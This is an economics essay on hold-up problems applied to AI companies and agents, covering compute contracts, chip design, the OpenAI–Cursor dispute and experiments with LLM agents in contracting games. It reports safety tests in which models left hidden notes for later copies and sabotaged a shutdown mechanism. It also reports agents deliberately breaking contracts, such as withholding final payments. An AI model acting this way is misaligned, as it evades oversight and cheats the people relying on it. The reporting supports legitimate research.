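If the customer, publisher B, owned the printing press, he would buy it at a cost of $4,000 a day, put it in the printer's shop and pay the printer $1,500 a day to run it. The printer would no longer have any money in the press, so B could not force a loss on him by cutting the price. If B paid less than the running cost, the printer could stop work without losing anything. B would now have the investment to protect, but he could move the press to another printer. If moving it cost him the equivalent of $300 a day, the first printer could not demand much more than $1,800 a day. The two sides would have about $300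 a day to fight over, compared with $2,000 when the printer owned the press.

The arrangement depends on the buyer being able to move the tool and find someone else to run it. It works better for the dies that stamp a car's panels than for a factory building, and it does not protect know-how that the supplier's workers have built up. It also depends on how much delay the buyer can tolerate. A car maker can draw on a stock of frames while it moves its tools, but a newspaper cannot print its editions far in advance.

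Customer-owned tools also complicate the statistics. Lafontaine and Slade generally treat a contract between separate firms as a market transaction, because the studies they review do. But a car maker that owns the dies in its supplier's factory has the right to decide how they are used, and Grossman and Hart would say it has integrated as far as the dies are concerned.

Coase's main example of a lasting contract was GM's with A. O. Smith, the Milwaukee frame maker that had tied much of its equipment to GM's cars. According to the 1978 argument, A. O. Smith should have feared that GM would cut the price it paid for frames, and GM should have feared for its supply. While preparing lectures in 1987, Coase looked into the two companies' relations and found that they had been harmonious for many decades.

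The visit to A. O. Smith had also made Coase doubt that GM needed its body plants close by. In 2000 he admitted that as a student he had overlooked the difference in shipping costs between bodies and frames, and the possibility that frames were cheaper to make in one very large plant. Benjamin Klein's 1988 reply had already pointed to large-scale production and to A. O. Smith's other customers.

If Klein is right about these differences, they help explain when a contract is enough. A supplier with several large customers can survive losing one, so no single customer can dictate its price. A car maker also has less reason to own a large plant that serves the whole industry, because its rivals may stop buying from the plant, as they did from Fisher Body after 1926.

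Coase's own explanation was that the prospect of losing business usually deters a firm from taking advantage of its partner. Klein accepts that this works within limits, which he describes in his theory of the self-enforcing range. They disagree about how often firms reach those limits, although Coase allowed in 1987 that equipment specific to one trading partner did sometimes lead to a merger.

The statistical evidence favours Coase's view that firms rarely merge to avoid hold-up, but it also supports Klein's view that specific investment matters. Specific investment makes a firm more likely to produce an input itself, but many firms with a lot at stake choose a long contract instead, and most vertically linked plants supply little to the firms that own them. Contracts are most likely to work when the customer can own and move the special tools, both sides expect to trade for years, and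 the supplier has other buyers. The pressure to integrate is strongest when the investment is know-how that the supplier acquires on the job, because the customer cannot buy it in advance and leave it in the supplier's plant, as it can with tools.

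## Can human suppliers hold up an AI agent?

When the publisher forces down the price of printing, the press owner loses money. An AI agent stops working when it runs out of computing, but someone else may lose the money. So we first need to know whose money a supplier would be taking.

### Who would bear the loss?

Hold-up by suppliers currently threatens mostly AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI sign the contracts for chips and data centres, and they pay if a supplier demands better terms. They are in the same position as General Motors (GM), so the theory applies to them without modification.

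AI agents acting for a principal also exist. Hadfield and Koh (2025) give two OpenAI products as examples in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Operator, released in January 2025, uses a web browser as a person would, and Codex, released that May, carries out long programming tasks. They also quote the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who imagined instructing an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. Suppose the agent spent $20,000 on packaging that fits only one wholesaler's product, and the wholesaler then raised its price. The person who put up the $100,000 would bear the loss, although the agent had made the mistake.

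An agent could still change the bargaining. Hadfield and Koh recall the economist Thomas Schelling's point that it can help to send a negotiator who cares less than you do about reaching agreement. If the press owner had left the talks to an agent that would refuse anything under $5,500, and publisher B knew this, B would have gained nothing by threatening him. But B could also use an agent, one that would never pay more than $4,000. The talks would then fail. The owner would have to print for publisher C for less money, and B would have no press. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents with such preferences could destroy the gains from trade.

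An AI agent acting for itself is hypothetical. It would need money or equipment that it could lose, and goals that the loss would set back. Hadfield and Koh cite safety tests in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. These tests are evidence that models can act on goals nobody gave them, but they do not show a model owning property. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for the computing that their agents use.

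### Testing each input

The risk of hold-up depends on whether the buyer has made a relationship-specific investment, how many suppliers remain afterwards, and what a contract can settle in advance. All three vary widely among the things an agent needs.

| Input | Relationship-specific investment | Suppliers left afterwards | What a contract can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | Some, in software tuned to one kind of chip | Several, unless all are full | Price, quantity and notice |
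| Chip design | More, in software and engineers' know-how | A few firms, or an in-house team | Price and delivery of existing chips |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | A great deal, in a design made for one factory's process | Very few | Price and quantity, but not a war or an earthquake |
| Electricity | A great deal, in a building that cannot move | Often one grid, or the owner's generators | Price, which a regulator may set |
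| Data-centre maintenance | Little, in knowledge of one site | Many technicians | Routine work and response times |
| Payments | Little | Many banks and payment firms | Fees and notice |
| Legal identity | Everything registered in one name | The state, or a person who lends a name | Very little if the agent cannot sue |

Suppose a company rents computing for its agents at $100 a day. Another supplier would charge $102, and moving the work there would cost the equivalent of $3 a day. The first supplier can therefore hold the company up for only about $5 a day before losing its business, even if the company would lose $1,000 a day without any computing.

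Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source AI, agreed to rent computing from SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection will pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, or about $6.3 billion in total. After the first three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Reflection can therefore leave at a cost of about $450 million, but SpaceXAI can also threaten to end the deal unless Reflection pays more. Reflection is safe from that threat if it can find other chips within 90 days.

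During a shortage, every other supplier may be full. Nobody then offers the $102 alternative, and a customer that leaves may have no computing at all. There could also be a glut. Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* quotes the investor Ken Griffin, who expects rental prices to collapse if suppliers build too much capacity.

Anthropic has paid to make switching between chip suppliers easier. According to Mint, it runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, with software that sends each job to the most suitable chip. Anthropic told investors that this flexibility "took years and significant investment to build". Klein and colleagues thought a worried publisher might keep a standby press. Anthropic's arrangement is similar but more useful, since it uses all four kinds of chip. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told a reporter that a customer who can move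 work between four platforms negotiates very differently from one who cannot. He said switching is still difficult, especially for training models, and that only the biggest AI companies can afford it.

Anthropic is more exposed to the cloud companies that also compete with it. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that these companies could favour their own AI models in pricing, placement or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through its cloud providers. Amazon and Google could therefore put pressure on Anthropic both as suppliers and as its route to customers.

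Long contracts limit some of these risks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI into 2029. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Such promises protect a supplier that builds a data centre for one customer and fears that the customer will later demand a lower price. They may protect Anthropic less, because an earlier version of the SpaceX deal let either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to the investor site inter.capital. If the later agreements keep that clause, Anthropic cannot count on SpaceX's computing for more than 90 days ahead, but I would want better evidence than one investor site.

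Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its computing bills continue. This is a serious business risk but not hold-up, because no customer provided more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so no single customer could force its prices down by threatening to leave.

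**Chip design and fabrication.** A company can buy chips from several designers or design its own, but few factories can make the most advanced chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra observes that companies have brought chip design in-house to varying extents but still depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the chips. Anthropic named its dependence on TSMC as a risk in its prospectus.

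Much of TSMC's power is the ordinary market power of a supplier with few rivals. Chip designers know before they start that few factories can make what they want, and TSMC can charge all of them a high price. Hold-up would begin only after a company had spent money fitting a design to TSMC's process. If that work cost $300 million and had to be repeated for another factory, TSMC could ask for up to $300 million more than it first quoted, assuming a rival would otherwise make the chips on the terms TSMC first quoted. A contract can fix the price and quantity in advance. It cannot guarantee chips after an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan, but those would be losses of supply rather than hold-up.

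Buying a factory might not solve the problem, because much of what makes it work is human assets. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. GM had the same difficulty in 1934, when it owned Fisher Body's plants but could not run them without the Fisher brothers. (Whether AI systems could learn such skills is a separate question.)

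Electricity fits Goldberg's 1976 description of a firm choosing a site. A data centre can go wherever power is cheap, but once it is built, the local grid may be its only source. The building's owner has made the specific investment, while a company that rents computing there can leave when its contract ends. Where a regulator sets electricity prices, the grid company cannot simply raise the price for one customer. The owner could also install generators, but would then need a fuel supplier. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that public attitudes to data-centre expansion could affect its access to electricity and water, a risk that a contract with the grid company would not remove.

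Technicians who repair cooling systems and replace failed machines have skills that they can use in many buildings. An owner can replace one who asks for too much, so a single technician usually has little bargaining power. Technicians who know the faults of one site have more, as do those who strike when the owner cannot wait, which would put the owner in the position of the peach farmer at harvest time. A data-centre owner can protect itself by keeping spare machines, and a company with computing in several places can move its work during a strike.

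**Payments and legal identity.** An agent acting for a principal can use the principal's bank account and sign contracts in the principal's name. If the bank raises its fees, the principal can switch to another.

An agent acting for itself would be much easier to hold up, because the law does not treat AI systems as persons who can own property or sue. Hadfield and Koh list which legal institutions AI agents will need as an open question for economists. For now, such an agent would need a person or company to hold its money. If a person held $100,000 for the agent, they could demand half of it as a fee, and the agent could not go to court or easily move the money. This is the clearest case of hold-up on the list. Buying the supplier would not solve it, because a human would legally own anything the agent bought and so have the residual control rights.

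### Depending on people and depending on one person

An AI agent may need people for almost everything without any one supplier being able to hold it up, because people usually compete for business. A household likewise needs shops but can change grocers. This objection is right about most of the inputs above, so the fact that AI agents need humans is not enough to show that humans can hold them up.

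AI may also increase the number of possible suppliers. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, argue that agents make it cheaper to connect services from different companies. (This is Tassilo Klein, not Benjamin or Peter Klein.) Ten services need 45 links if each connects directly to every other, but only ten if they all use one shared standard. A firm could then replace one service without rebuilding its links to the rest, so it would have less reason to own any of them.

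Klein and Wieczorek accept that highly specific investments, such as a company's central database, still encourage integration to prevent hold-up. Their argument also depends on agents' work being easy to check, and on nobody gaining control of the shared standard and charging for access. They founded a company that sells this kind of technology, so they have an interest in the prediction. They are also writing mainly about software, and a shared standard would not increase the number of leading-edge chip factories.

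People can also stop competing and act together, through a union, as the peach pickers did, or through a government's laws. For example, ITPro quotes Jan Karstens, an executive at the software company Avantra, as saying that the authorities ordered Anthropic in the summer of 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models. Karstens says the company could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. He says customers who had prepared for losing a supplier barely noticed, while the others "had to scramble". This is one executive's account of an order to one company, but it suggests that a government can quickly cut off a service many people rely on, whatever their contracts promise.

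A tax resembles hold-up more closely, and Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among its risks. Suppose a data centre earns $150 million a year, costs $40 million a year to run and needs another $100 million a year to repay the cost of building it. If the state announces a tax of more than $10 million a year before construction, nobody will build it. Once it is built, the owner will keep it running under a tax of almost $110 million a year, unless the equipment can be moved or sold. If the chips would bring the owner $60 million a year in another country, the state can take no more than $50 million a year.

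In this example, a second country limits what the first can take, just as publisher C limited what B could take. Joint action therefore works better if many countries adopt the same rule, but each has a reason to abandon it to attract the business. A country's law can punish a firm that breaks the rule, but no equivalent authority governs all countries. Suppliers would also have to recognise which customers are AI agents, which is difficult when an agent buys in a person's name. Such a rule would be easiest to enforce through banks, because they have to know whose account they are opening.

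People would also lose from a refusal to supply AI. According to ITPro, the software company Zapier polled 500 American executives, and 47 per cent said their businesses would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Zapier sells automation, so it has an interest in this result, and executives may overstate their dependence on AI. Still, a threat to cut off computing to AI is less credible if carrying it out would also stop the businesses of the people making the threat.

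So joint action is possible, but it takes more than a shared wish to charge AI agents more. It is most likely where a government already has authority over a few suppliers, as with chip factories and banks. Many government rules on suppliers would not be hold-up, because their purpose would not be to extract money. A government that limited computing for safety reasons, for example, might reduce the value of an agent's investments without asking for anything in return.

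### Why AI companies are making their own chips

AI companies have been bringing chip design in-house while mostly leaving manufacturing to others. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the chip company Broadcom to develop a processor. eWeek's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build Its Own AI Chip* describes this as part of an effort to rely less on suppliers such as Nvidia and gain more control. OpenAI presented the chip, called Jalapeño, in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its own chips to power 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029.

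Anthropic followed in August 2026 with a plan to design custom chips. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) attributes the plan to a shortage of processors, while *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) attributes it to the cost of Nvidia's chips. Martindale also mentions a report that Samsung would make Anthropic's chips, which would leave Anthropic a little less dependent on TSMC.

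A company may integrate because of cost or scarcity even when it faces no risk of hold-up. If it thinks Nvidia charges everyone too much, it may design its own chips to save money. During a shortage, it may do so because it cannot buy enough chips at a reasonable price. A company that fears hold-up worries instead that Nvidia will raise the price for it in particular once it has built its software around Nvidia's chips.

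"Control" comes closer to this. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip work, told Axios that Jalapeño gives the company "full stack control". Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that companies should not rely on somebody else's processor for such an important part, though he sells custom chips, so we should discount his advice. Ho also talked about providing computing efficiently and cheaply. Control could mean protection from a supplier's demands, but it could also mean a chip that suits OpenAI's models better.

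In-house chips can improve a company's bargaining position even if it makes few of them, as owning the equipment did for the investor in the earlier example. Statements about cost may therefore understate how much bargaining power matters, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

In-house design has also shifted dependence to other suppliers. OpenAI relies on Broadcom to turn its design into a product, and Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is expected to make it. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI had considered building its own factories but dropped the idea because of the cost and time. Owning a design is a little like owning the dies in a supplier's plant, since OpenAI decides what the chip does. But a car maker can move its dies to another factory, while a chip designer would have to redo much of the work to switch. Tom's Hardware also says that companies designing their own chips rely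 on Nvidia more than ever.

Some AI companies own their data centres and others rent, often from rivals. SpaceX, which develops its own models, rents out computing at its Colossus 2 data centre to Reflection, and Anthropic has become one of SpaceX's largest customers. Forkast lists Amazon, Google, SpaceX, AMD, Microsoft's Azure and a start-up called Volta among Anthropic's sources of computing, with Meta in early talks. If Anthropic feared hold-up above all else, we might expect it to own more of its computing. Instead, it buys from several suppliers, which protects it from hold-up without the cost of building everything itself and helps it get scarce chips sooner.

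### OpenAI and Cursor

The most public supply dispute of 2026 was over AI models supplied by an AI company. Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose between models from different companies, had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when SpaceX bought it for $60 billion. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and had already been training a model with Cursor.

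SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed cut-off on 12 November. Until then, it would keep existing models available but provide no new ones. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited Twitter, which had broken a contract after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk's admission under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI.

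The cut-off never happened, because OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that it set no new deadline. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models would stay in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and that users would also get Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI said that the deal strengthened the protections on how customers use its models and their outputs. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

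This looks like hold-up in some respects. SpaceX had just spent $60 billion on Cursor, which many people used with OpenAI's models. OpenAI then threatened to withdraw them and three months later had a contract with better protections. But OpenAI had not broken its contract, which let it cancel for a limited time after a change of owner, and SpaceX could have allowed for that clause in the price. OpenAI also announced that it was leaving, gave the longest notice the contract allowed and did not publicly ask for more money.

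SpaceX had alternatives too. Users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to the tool and paid OpenAI directly, and the tool also offered models from other companies. Losing OpenAI's models would have made the tool less convenient, and perhaps less popular, but it would still have worked.

Competition may explain the threat better than hold-up does. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interpreted the threat as a sign that AI companies were using access to their models as a competitive weapon. OpenAI sells Codex, and a rival owned Cursor by then. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic reports speculation by the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its own stock-market listing, and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a customer for its data centres.

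SpaceX's purchase of Cursor put Cursor's supply at risk. SpaceX gained a coding tool and a partner for training its own model, but a supplier that had dealt with the independent Cursor for years did not trust its new owner. Fisher Body likewise lost its other car-making customers when GM bought it outright. A firm that integrates to secure one input can lose another if the supplier of that second input is a competitor.

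## How do AI agents behave when a trading partner can hold them up?

The disputes over chips and AI models have so far been between companies, whose managers decide what to build and how hard to bargain. Researchers study how AI agents would make these decisions by having them trade with each other in simulated games. In the October 2026 preprint *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play a hold-up game. They took its structure from an experiment that Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) ran with people in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, so the two sets of results can be compared.

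### The game, worked backwards

A seller has one unit to sell, such as a water-treatment system for an aquarium, and only one possible buyer. The seller can adapt the unit to the buyer's tanks for $8,000. The unit is worth $10,000 to the buyer as it stands and $22,000 once adapted. Adapting it therefore adds $12,000 of value, and after the $8,000 cost the two sides together gain $4,000. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but a court cannot verify it, so a contract cannot make the price depend on the adaptation.

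Economists solve such a game by backward induction. They work out the best final move for each possible situation, then the best move before that, and so on back to the start.

Suppose there is no contract, and the buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer after the seller has decided whether to adapt. If the seller has adapted, it has already spent the $8,000. An offer of $1,000 leaves it $7,000 down, but refusing would leave it $8,000 down, so it accepts. If it has not adapted, it also accepts $1,000, and keeps all of it. The buyer has no reason to offer more in either case, so the seller does better not to adapt. (An equal split would not help either, since half of the extra $12,000 is less than the $8,000 the seller spent.)

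With an option, the buyer has the right but not the duty to buy at $15,000. If the buyer does not use it, no sale can ever take place. The buyer will pay $15,000 for an adapted unit worth $22,000 to it, but not for an unadapted one worth $10,000. So the seller sells only if it adapts, and each side ends up $7,000 ahead.

The option stops working if the buyer can decline it and then make its own offer. The buyer would gain $7,000 by using the option on an adapted unit, but $21,000 by declining it and offering $1,000. The seller will accept that offer because it has already spent the $8,000. The seller can work this out in advance, so it does not adapt, just as if there were no contract.

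Hoppe and Schmitz also tested a fixed price of $15,000, payable whether or not the seller adapts. The seller would save the $8,000 by not adapting, so a buyer who expects this refuses to sign.

### People and agents in the same game

The people in the experiment played with the same numbers, but in euros instead of thousands of dollars. The table gives the seller's profit in thousands of dollars. It assumes that a buyer who is free to name a price offers 1 and that, under the fixed price, the buyer has signed.

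| Terms | Seller's profit if it adapts | Seller's profit if it does not | Human pairs in which the seller invested | AI games in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −7 | 1 | 41.5% (22 of 53) | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | 7 | 15 | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 0% |
| Option at 15 | 7 | 0 | 90.9% (50 of 55) | 100% |
| Option at 15 that the buyer can replace with its own offer | −7 | 1 | 67.2% (43 of 64) | 0% |

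Two in five human sellers adapted without a contract, far more than the theory predicts. A seller who does this gains only if the buyer pays at least $8,000 more for the adapted unit, which is two-thirds of the value that adapting adds. Other laboratory experiments that Yao and colleagues review suggest that fairness explains some of this behavior, and that people find promises to treat them fairly more believable than threats.

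The renegotiable option is harder to explain. Fair-minded buyers might reward a seller for adapting, but they could do the same without a contract, so that kind of fairness should lead to the same investment in both cases. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract gave people a reference point, an idea Hart and Moore proposed in 2008. Once both sides have signed a contract for $15,000, a buyer who offers $1,000 denies the seller something it feels entitled to, even though the contract permits the offer.

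Yao and colleagues wrote 96 versions of the story, set in 32 kinds of business, and tripled the amounts in half of them. Each agent received the full rules and an instruction to maximise its firm's profit. They ran every version under the four sets of terms in the table and a fifth with no contract, where the prompt mentioned $15,000 as a commonly quoted, non-binding price. With three pairings of the two models, this made 1,440 games.

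The sellers adapted in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the others. Mentioning the $15,000 had no effect on its own, and neither did putting it in an option that the buyer could set aside. In one game with the renegotiable option, the Opus seller gave the textbook reasoning that the buyer would decline the option and offer about nothing, the seller would accept, and adapting would therefore cost it 8 for no return. The 1,440 games are less evidence than they sound, because they are a handful of decisions retold in different settings and the models gave the same answer nearly every time.

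No seller adapted without protection, so these games could not show whether the sellers were right to expect such low offers. To find out, the researchers told separate buyer agents that the seller had adapted the unit and asked what they would pay. No buyer offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 to it, or $66,000 in the stories with tripled amounts, and none used the renegotiable option. A seller who had trusted these buyers would have lost nearly all of the cost of adapting.

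In a further 1,152 games, Yao and colleagues tested whether the agents played this way only because the prompt told them to maximise profit. They deleted that instruction from half of the prompts. They also stopped asking sellers to write down the revenue they expected, which might have led them to make the calculation. The sellers still adapted in every game with the strict option and in no game without a contract or with the renegotiable option. The instruction was therefore not the only cause. But the prompts still described each agent as acting for the buyer or the seller, and one of the two wordings still called the payoffs profit, so an agent with a broader brief might play differently.

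### Calculation or a remembered answer?

Many economics textbooks cover hold-up, and Hadfield and Koh point out that language models train on such textbooks. A model could therefore give the right answer by recalling that option contracts protect investment, without reasoning it out. Hadfield and Koh also had reason to doubt that models could do the reasoning, because in one 2024 test of strategic economic problems the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33 per cent better than guessing.

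Yao and colleagues therefore changed the numbers so that the remembered answer would be wrong. In one of the new games, adapting costs 8, the unit is worth 14 unadapted and 42 adapted, and the option price is 10. The buyer will use the option even on an unadapted unit, because it is worth 4 more than the price. A seller earns 2 by adapting and 10 by not adapting, so anyone following the rule "adapt if the option price covers the cost" would earn less. No seller adapted in the 48 games of this kind.

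Another rule a seller could follow is to adapt whenever the option price exceeds the value of the unadapted unit, since the buyer will then buy only an adapted one. This rule fails when the unit is worth 17 unadapted and 63 adapted, the option price is 21, and adapting costs 30, because adapting would secure the sale but lose the seller 9. The test of this rule was much weaker, because the GPT-6.1 Sol sellers refused to sign such contracts and so never had to decide whether to adapt. Both sides signed in only nine games, all with an Opus seller, and no seller adapted. When the option price was high enough to make adapting profitable, every seller adapted.

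These tests show that the agents followed the payoffs when an option was available. The tests cannot show this for the renegotiable option, because in theory it fails at every price, so changing the price never makes adapting the right answer. The agents could still have produced the zero in the last row of the table from memory instead of by following the payoffs.

In a separate game, the AI agent is a buyer who can invest before the price is set, and the seller is a simple pricing program. In one version, the buyer is a film studio that can fit its walls with mounts that suit only one supplier's motion-capture equipment. The first set of mounts costs $15,000 and raises the value of the deal from $80,000 to $145,000. A second set costs the same and raises the value to $167,500, and a third adds only $5,000 to it.

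If the program names the price, it takes all but $500 of the value, so the studio should not invest. If the studio's agent names the price, it can pay $500 and keep the rest, so it should buy two sets. Across the 96 versions of this game, Opus and Sol chose the most profitable level of investment in all 768 decisions. They invested nothing when the program held the bargaining power and the right amount when they held it, so the two models do not simply assume that specific investments are a mistake.

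Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also avoided investing when the program named the price, with two exceptions. When they named the price themselves, Haiku fell $31,800 short of the best possible profit, which averaged $137,000, and Luna fell $88,900 short. Most of Luna's loss came from offering prices far above the lowest the program would have accepted. When the prompt spelled out how the program would respond, Haiku's shortfall dropped to $5,100 and Luna's to $37,200, which suggests that they had misjudged how the program would respond and were not just being generous. Some of Haiku's loss came from replies that its provider refused to give. A firm that sent one of these models to negotiate might lose little to hold-up but a great deal by overpaying.

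### From fear of hold-up to integration

The experiment tests the first half of the 1978 argument, that a party who expects hold-up will not invest. It cannot test the second half, that the party will respond by taking over its partner, because the rules did not allow takeovers. If one firm had owned both sides, it would have paid the $8,000 and kept the extra $12,000, so in theory a merger would have solved the problem. But nobody has shown whether these agents would propose a merger or how much they would pay for one.

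Both sides in these games were AI agents, but the sellers weren't told this, so they would probably have refused to adapt for a human buyer too. That might be too cautious with people. If some human buyers pay fairly for an adapted unit, an agent that assumes none will loses profitable business, though the investment rates alone don't show how well the human sellers did. None of the studies here pairs an AI investor with a human who can hold it up, which is the experiment we would want for an AI agent that depends on human suppliers.

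Unlike real traders, each side also knew exactly what the unit was worth to the other. The rules said that the parties would never meet again, so neither had any reason to protect a reputation. GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every game between two agents, so Opus never played against itself. Each agent acted for an invented firm, so the experiment provides no evidence about AI agents acting for themselves.

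Yao and colleagues recommend that a firm whose agent invests for another firm's agent should use an option contract that bans renegotiation, with a price above both the cost and the unadapted value but below the adapted value. In their game, that is any price between $10,000 and $22,000. The ban would be hard to enforce, however. If the buyer declines the option on an adapted unit, the seller is left with a unit that is worthless to it but worth $22,000 to the buyer, so both would gain from dropping the ban and agreeing on a new price. The experimenters could prevent this by ending the game, but two firms would need another way to commit to the ban.

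### What agents do when nobody enforces the contract

In Yao and colleagues' game, payment was automatic once the buyer used its option. Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) removed that assurance in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. In their simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a supplier agree on a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over 11 weeks. The customer pays in some weeks, and the supplier buys ingredients and delivers dishes in the others. Prices may change, food may spoil and deliveries may go missing. No court enforces the contract, and the two cannot talk after signing.

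To test whether agents keep their promises, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with a computer program that honours a contract as long as the other side does. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract without provocation in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. It earned an average payoff of 366, against 344 for a customer that kept its word. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in about 42 per cent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29 per cent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16 per cent, while the honest program failed in about 3 per cent.

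A customer who withholds payment keeps the money rather than using it to demand a better deal, so this is not quite hold-up. But like the press owner, the supplier is exposed because it has spent money it can't recover. The agents broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so bad luck was not the main cause of the breaches. A preliminary analysis of their written reasoning, aided by a language model, classed about 94 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56 per cent of the suppliers'.

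The researchers had told the agents only to maximise their own payoff. Adding an instruction not to break the contract first, or saying that the parties would deal with each other again, sharply reduced both breaches and the agents' earnings. Suppliers earned much less than the honest program. Agents quickly stopped cooperating with a partner who cheated, though Claude Opus 5 as a supplier took longer than the others and lost money before it stopped. Results were similar when the story was about hotel cleaning or AI hosting.

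The same agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but none of the contracts included a clause for what should happen if a delivery fell short. In one of the two most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models agreed on terms that could be expected to leave both sides better off. When prompted, the agents added such clauses, but this did little to make the contracts easier to keep. A better language for writing contracts evidently does not help the writer foresee more of what could go wrong.

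*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) reports that enforcement by computer code helped in a game where two copies of the same model cross a small board of coloured squares. Each move costs a token of the matching colour. Each player has mostly one colour, so it may need its partner's tokens. In the version most relevant to hold-up, a player can only promise to pay for some of the other's later moves. Whoever pays first has to trust the other to pay when its turn comes.

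Across six models, players failed to keep about a third of their promises, sometimes because they had run out of tokens. Haiku 4.5 broke 1 per cent of its promises, and the small open model Qwen-3-30B broke 94 per cent. When players could agree beforehand on which squares each would pay for, and a program made the transfers automatically, the pairs' average combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79 per cent of the time, up from 61 per cent.

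Players did worse with a contract in ordinary language, where another model judged which moves it covered, than with no contract. Both players finished only 46 per cent of the time. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish the game, but players with the ordinary-language contract made fewer further deals, often explaining that the contract already gave them what they needed. The evidence is limited, since most of the models are old and played each board only once, but it shows how a contract with gaps can be worse than none if the parties believe it is complete.

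Agents also seem to prefer enforceable terms when they can choose. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Samuel Kirshner and colleagues in which one model hires another, whose payoff falls as it puts in more effort. The employer can offer an enforceable incentive contract, rely on trust, or promise a bonus. The models favoured the enforceable contract, especially when they reasoned for longer. Yao and colleagues report that human employers in the same kind of game often chose the bonus.

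## Could contracts and repeated trade protect AI agents without integration?

In the catering simulation, agents broke far fewer contracts when the researchers said that the parties would deal with each other again. A supplier that hopes to sell to a customer for years risks losing those sales if it exploits the customer today, even if no court would punish it. An AI agent whose suppliers all faced this risk would have less need to own what they supply.

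### What future business is worth

Klein and colleagues thought that firms generally rely on this protection as well as on written contracts. They cite a 1963 study by Stewart Macaulay, who found that businesses mostly work through informal understandings and hardly ever turn to the law. The customer can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but the supplier loses nothing by this if the price only just covers its running costs. So the customer has to pay a premium above those costs. The supplier will deal fairly as long as the future premiums, discounted to the present, are worth more than the one-time gain from hold-up.

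Suppose an AI agent pays a firm to maintain its computers, at a premium of 2 a period. The discount factor is 0.9, which means that a payment due next period is worth nine-tenths of the same payment today. The firm already has this period's premium, so it counts only the later ones:

2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18

If the firm could gain 10 by demanding more money during a breakdown, it would do better to keep its word. Now suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance each period that the agent will no longer need the firm, perhaps because robots have taken over the work. Each future payment then has to survive that risk as well as the discounting, so the factor falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72:

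2 × 0.72 / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 5.1

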